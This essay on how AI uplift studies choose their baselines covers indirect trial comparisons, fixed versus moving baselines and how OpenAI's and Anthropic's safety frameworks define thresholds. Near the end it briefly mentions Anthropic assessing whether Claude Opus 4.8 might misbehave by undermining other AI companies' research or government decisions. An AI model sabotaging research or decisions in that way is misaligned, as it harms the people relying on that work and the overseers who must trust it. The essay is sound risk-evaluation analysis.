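When the models worked alone, their grades rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in training computation, and the best averaged more than 6 out of 7. People using strong models often handed in worse work than the models could have produced alone. Merali suggests that users pull a strong model's output back towards their own level. Users may also have stopped once the work seemed good enough, or used less of the model's answer than they could have. Whatever the reason, comparing the models working alone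 would greatly overstate how much these users gained from an upgrade.

Merali's headline 81% increase in earnings per minute doesn't measure the gain from an upgrade either, because it compares using any AI with using none. It also depends on the statistical adjustment. The adjusted estimate is a rise of $0.56 from $0.69, while the unadjusted rise is $0.49 from $0.98, or 50%.

If a job takes an hour with a free model, the translation estimate implies that a model with ten times the training computation would cut it to about 53 minutes. The estimate for office work implies 56 minutes, with a plausible range of 50 to 63. Neither estimate is for a particular product release. Both experiments tested chat models on short tasks, so the estimates shouldn't be applied to current agents on week-long projects.

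### When two trials can stand in for one

If no trial has compared the new model with the replacement, researchers may be able to subtract one trial's result from another's. In the running example, one trial could compare the new model with web search, and another could compare the free model with web search. The estimated value above replacement would be

(0.60 − 0.30) − (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.10

This is called an indirect comparison. It works if both trials use the same task, scoring and comparison arm, and if their participants are similar. The free model's advantage over web search must also be the same in both settings. It is safer than directly comparing the 60% with the 50%, because anything that raises every score in one trial by the same amount cancels out.

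The errors don't cancel, though. If the trials have different participants, their variances add:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

With a standard error of 0.06 in each trial, the standard error of the difference is about 0.085. The estimated difference of 0.10 has a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.27. Each trial could show beyond reasonable doubt that its model beats web search without the two together showing which model is better.

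An indirect comparison also needs four times as many people. By the earlier formula, a direct trial needs 100 people in each of two arms to detect a difference of 0.10 when the standard deviation is 0.25. Researchers need 200 people in each of four arms, or 800 in all, to get the same precision by subtracting one trial's effect from the other's. An indirect comparison therefore makes sense mainly when the trials already exist.

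In Anthropic's virology trials, the Opus 4.5 group and its internet-only comparison group both had four days instead of three. Subtracting one group's average number of critical failures from the other's removes the effect of the extra day only if the day helped both groups equally. If it lowered the internet-only group's average by two failures and didn't change the Opus 4.5 group's, the subtraction would make Opus 4.5 look two failures less helpful than it would have in a three-day trial.

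Even if the extra day helped everyone equally, the groups are so small that, with a standard deviation of two failures, an indirect comparison of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5 would be uncertain by about 2.7 failures in either direction. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists only one internet-only group, so subtracting its average from both models' results leaves the difference at 2.3.

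Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a new drug against an established one without a placebo group. To estimate how much better the new drug is than a placebo, they have to assume that the established drug still works as well as it did in earlier placebo trials. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption. It can fail if the patients, doses or other treatments have changed.

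For language models, constancy can fail because web search changes. Suppose the free model's trial took place before search engines added AI answers, when people succeeded 30% of the time with search and 50% with the model. By the time of the new model's trial, people succeed 40% of the time with search and 60% with the new model. The uplift is 20 percentage points in both trials, so subtracting one from the other puts the new model's value above replacement at zero. But if people still succeed 50% of the time with the free model, the true value is 10 points.

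Whether the free model's effect stays the same across tasks also depends on how it is measured. In the first trial, the free model multiplies the odds of success by about 2.3, which raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. If it multiplies the odds by the same amount on an easier task, where 80% of people succeed with search, the success rate rises to about 90%, a gain of 10 points. Researchers therefore have to decide which measure they expect to stay the same, preferably before they see the results.

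Comparing models across two trials can give a different result from testing them directly, even if the trials meet all these conditions on paper, so a new trial should include the free model if possible. A web-search arm is also useful because, when the models score similarly, it helps show whether both helped or neither did. Anthropic's trial on designing biological workflows had an internet-only group, so its similar results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 can't mean that neither model helped.

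## Should the baseline stay fixed or move as free tools improve?

A trial that compares a new model with an older one goes out of date when a better tool becomes free. Researchers can then switch to the best substitute now available (a moving baseline) or keep comparing models with the tools available on a stated date (a fixed baseline). After several releases, the two baselines can produce very different estimates of how much a model adds.

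Suppose people succeed at a task 30% of the time with the free tools available on some starting date. Ten models then come out, each raising the success rate by another 3 percentage points, and each becomes free before the next one arrives. A regulator wants extra safeguards for any model that adds at least 10 percentage points.

| Model | Success rate | Gain over the best free tool at the time | Gain over the starting point |
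|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

With the moving baseline, no model reaches the threshold, although together the ten have doubled the success rate. With the fixed baseline, the fourth model crosses it and the tenth exceeds it three times over. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the baseline hide a large change in what people can do.

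Small trials make the problem worse. Detecting a difference between 57% and 60% takes about 4,200 people per arm, compared with about 40 for a difference between 30% and 60%. If ten trials of ordinary size each compared a new model with the previous one, all ten could easily show no significant difference.

The outcome also depends on how quickly models become free. If each model becomes free only when the fourth one after it comes out, every model from the fourth onwards is 0.12 better than its replacement, and all of them cross the threshold. The ten values above replacement then sum to 1.02, although the success rate has risen by only 0.30, because each improvement counts towards the value of every new model until it becomes free. The values add up to the total rise only if each model becomes the next one's replacement.

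### The case for a moving baseline

A developer deciding whether to release the tenth model needs the moving baseline, because if it withholds the model, people will use the ninth and succeed 57% of the time. Withholding the tenth would prevent about 30 successes per 1,000 attempts, not the 300 that the fixed baseline would suggest. This difference matters if the safeguards under consideration would also block many legitimate users. In debates about open-weight models, *marginal risk* means the extra risk beyond what existing technology allows.

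Even those 30 may only be delayed, since open models have tended to catch up within months. The delay could still be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

But ten developers could each make this argument correctly about their own models. Today's best free tool is the wrong baseline for a rule that covers all ten. Without any of the models, people would have only the tools they started with, so the rule would prevent 300 successes per 1,000 attempts.

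The argument is also weaker when the developer made the substitute itself. If the ninth model is one of its own closed models, the developer can still add safeguards to it or withdraw it, which it couldn't do if the weights were open. The choice is then between having both models available and having neither, and the difference could be much more than 0.03.

A moving baseline also assumes that releasing a model doesn't change what anyone else does. Releasing the tenth model might push competitors to release theirs sooner, or give them outputs to train on. Those effects would raise the baseline for the eleventh model and make it look less important, instead of counting against the tenth.

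### The case for a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline measures how far a capability has spread. A health agency deciding how much to spend on detecting outbreaks needs to know whether novices now succeed twice as often as they used to, whichever company's model made the difference. A fixed baseline also prevents each developer from using the previous developer's release to justify its own, and it allows results from different years to be measured from the same starting point.

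A fixed baseline is much less useful for telling later models apart. Once the fourth model has crossed the threshold, every better model crosses it too, so the regulator can't use the threshold to compare the tenth model with the fifth. Someone also has to choose the date at which to fix the baseline. If it were the free tools available just after the second model, the sixth model would be the first to cross, instead of the fourth.

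Even if researchers could recreate the web of 2021, without AI, the participants would have changed since then. The researcher who described the boiling frog pointed out that the same people would perform differently in a second study six months later, because they would be more familiar with language models. A team could reuse the old score of 30% instead of running a new comparison arm, but this would carry the usual risks of comparing across trials.

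Paskov and colleagues warn that a shifting baseline makes small gains hard to detect and that an outdated one no longer reflects realistic conditions. Keeping a baseline current is also expensive. Another interviewee said that testing the next model in a human trial means recruiting new people, while a benchmark can simply be run again.

A study can report gains over both baselines, since the two comparisons measure different things. For the tenth model, it would report a gain of 30 points over the tools of the starting date and 3 points over the best free model. A regulator would still need a rule for models with a large gain over the fixed baseline and a small gain over the moving one, as most models late in such a series would have. One reasonable rule is to use the fixed baseline to decide whether a model needs safeguards, and the moving baseline to help decide how strict they should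 be.

### The baselines in developers' rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a roughly fixed baseline. A model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs them during development too. OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if it is "net new" and meets four other conditions. A risk is net new if nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill using existing tools, such as those available in 2021, without frontier AI. Because the test leaves out frontier AI, a rival's release of a frontier model can't stop a risk from counting as net new.

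Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, also has thresholds that refer to the past.

| Threshold | What the developer compares the model with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | What novices could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | What its own researchers could do in 2024 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical (one of two tests) | The pace of AI progress in 2024 |
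| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | "Existing bottlenecks", with no date |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | What a well-funded team could do with, for example, the best models of 2023 |
| Anthropic, automated AI research (one of two tests) | The expected pace, and the fastest sustained pace, of AI progress without significant help from AI |

OpenAI's biological threshold uses a 2021 baseline, before ChatGPT existed, so it comes close to measuring uplift over no model. OpenAI's researchers already had language models by 2024, the baseline year for its AI research threshold, so that threshold leaves out whatever those models contributed. If AI had made researchers 1.25 times as productive by 2024 and makes them 2.5 times as productive now, the gain since 2024 is only a factor of 2.

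Anthropic avoids this by comparing progress with a period in which AI contributed little. It looks for a doubling of the pace, a high standard because progress compounds. If a year's progress is normally equivalent to a ninefold increase in training computation, doubling the pace means the equivalent of an 81-fold increase in one year.

Anthropic added the 2023 date to its weapons threshold when it rewrote the threshold in May 2026, according to its card for Claude Opus 4.8. The earlier wording referred to models that could "significantly help" certain groups, without specifying what help those groups already had. Anthropic considers the new wording a clarification.

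Some of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry still have no stated baseline. One asks developers to argue that their products will not make users significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. All ten models in the example might pass if the baseline is the last free model, but the later ones would probably fail if it is the starting point.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mixes both kinds of baseline. The company published it in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, Tier 1 includes models that offer minimal advantage over publicly available information or search engines, while Tier 2 keeps the comparison with the tools of 2021. As free tools improve, a new model could fit both descriptions, like the tenth model in the example,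 which offers little beyond what is already public but a great deal beyond the starting point. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by setting a date for the Tier 1 comparison as well.

These rules may soon change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). It was still using the framework in September, when it classified its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*). By mid-November it had described further changes to its process, such as new safety cases (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026), but it appears not to have published a successor to the 2025 version of the framework.

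### When a rival releases a comparable model

OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

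The reasoning is the same as for a moving baseline. If people can get dangerous help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm. The conditions are sensible, but they set no minimum level of protection. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's comparable model blocks 60%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 65%. If another company then releases a model that blocks 30%, OpenAI could go down to 35% and still be more protective than the weakest company.

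The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but each relaxation could add too little risk to be meaningful while the total becomes large. OpenAI could address this by measuring the added risk from the date of its first adjustment instead of the latest one.

Other companies' models also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from rival models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI doesn't list the three conditions for this step, so the weight the group gives to those models matters a great deal.

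Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what others did. It dropped that promise in the third version of its policy, in February 2026. It argued that total risk depends on every developer, and that if careful companies paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic promises to follow the recommendations in some situations where it is confident that its competitors are too.

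OpenAI may do less if others do less, while Anthropic has promised to do more if others do too. Both companies define their thresholds relative to the past, but their responses depend partly on competitors. Anthropic's argument is a good reason to doubt that one company's pause would make the world safer, but it doesn't justify measuring a model's effect against its rivals' latest releases, and Anthropic's thresholds don't do that.

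### Claude Opus 4.8 and a model few people could use

Anthropic did not run a new uplift trial of Claude Opus 4.8 because it considered the model no more capable than Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to be below its threshold for novel weapons. But few people could use Mythos Preview, while Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, was the most capable model Anthropic had made generally available.

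For a fixed threshold, the argument is valid. Leaving out tools and skill, if people do no better with Opus 4.8 than with Mythos Preview, then

Y(Opus 4.8) − Y(2023 tools) ≤ Y(Mythos Preview) − Y(2023 tools)

Both models are measured against the same baseline, so the weaker one can't cross a threshold that the stronger one did not reach, regardless of who could use Mythos Preview.

We learn little about what the release of Opus 4.8 changed by comparing it with Mythos Preview. Suppose a team succeeds 60% of the time with Mythos Preview, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 50% with the best model the public had before. Opus 4.8 is 3 points behind the frontier but 7 points better than what the public already had. To measure the 7-point gain, Anthropic would have had to compare Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 and with rivals' public models.

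The card has some evidence of this kind, from models working alone. On a test of virology questions with images, Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, Opus 4.7 scored 0.50 and Mythos Preview scored 0.574, so the public gained nothing from the new model on that test. In cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most tests without safeguards, but about the same with them. These results suggest, but can't show, that Opus 4.8's value above Opus 4.7 was small in both areas.

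The comparison with Mythos Preview also relies mainly on automated tests. Opus 4.8 did worse than Mythos Preview on seven of nine general life-science tests, tied on one and did better on one. So people would plausibly do no better with Opus 4.8, but a trial could have shown that they understood its answers more easily or caught more of its mistakes.

Despite the argument, Anthropic kept its strong filters against known chemical and biological weapons. It found the results consistent with significant uplift for people with basic technical training. It also considered the wider release when it assessed the risk that the model itself might misbehave, for instance by undermining research at other AI companies or government decisions.

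Another of Anthropic's rules could prevent a slow drift. The company must publish a new risk analysis if a new model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. Suppose "significantly" means at least 0.10 and each model improves by 0.03. The first three models after an analysis could be released without a new one, but the fourth would need one because it would be 0.12 better than the last analysed model. However, if a short analysis based on automated tests counts as much as a full one, Anthropic could reset the comparison by publishing a short one with every release, and the drift would return.

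### Four times as productive as what?

Companies can also leave out the baseline when they describe their own work. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview includes a survey of its technical staff that seems to put their productivity gain at about fourfold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, questions what the figure means, since Anthropic gave almost no details of the survey. It distinguishes four things such a claim could mean.

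| Possible meaning | What "four times" would say |
|---|---|
| Faster workers | AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast without it |
| More workers | AI is as useful as having four times as many similar staff without it |
| Faster current work | Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI |
| Share of work | AI did three-quarters of the work |

The first meaning is the strongest. Four times as many people get less done than the original group would if it worked four times as fast, because a larger group has to coordinate and can't divide every job. The third meaning corresponds to METR's uplift on new tasks, so it can greatly exaggerate the gain.

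All four meanings compare AI with no AI, or almost none. The claim would be much stronger if the staff were instead comparing Mythos Preview with the model they had used a month earlier. Suppose the earlier model had already doubled their productivity. A fourfold gain over that model would make them eight times as productive as they would be without AI, while a fourfold gain over no AI would mean that the upgrade had only doubled their productivity. The boiling-frog problem applies here too, since ten upgrades that each raise productivity by 15% multiply it by about four. Someone could truthfully report "15%" or "four times", depending on the baseline.

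Redwood's tentative guess is that AI was making Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast in the first sense. To estimate what this does to AI progress, it assumes that

research progress = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

and that research accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs providing the rest. If staff worked four times as fast and had the same computing power, research would go about 2.15 times as fast and AI progress as a whole about 1.75 times. With the guess of 1.55, the same formula gives about 1.2. The first result is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and the second is nowhere near it.

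These figures are rough. Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 for staff speed somewhat plausible, and across that range a fourfold speed-up would make AI progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. Even so, the choice of definition matters at least as much as the uncertainty about the exponent.

Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress in this way would take about ten times as much uplift as it had observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood thinks about 5.3-fold would be enough if uplift means faster workers. Both estimates could be reasonable if the survey measured something much weaker than that, such as a general impression of being more productive. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell what the survey measured without the wording of the question.

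Redwood suggests that Anthropic publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it, and that an outside group survey staff who understand the different definitions. The question should also name a baseline. Anthropic could ask its staff how much they would get done in a week with no AI, and how much with only the previous model. Staff probably remember working with the previous model better than working with no AI, since many may not have worked without AI for years.
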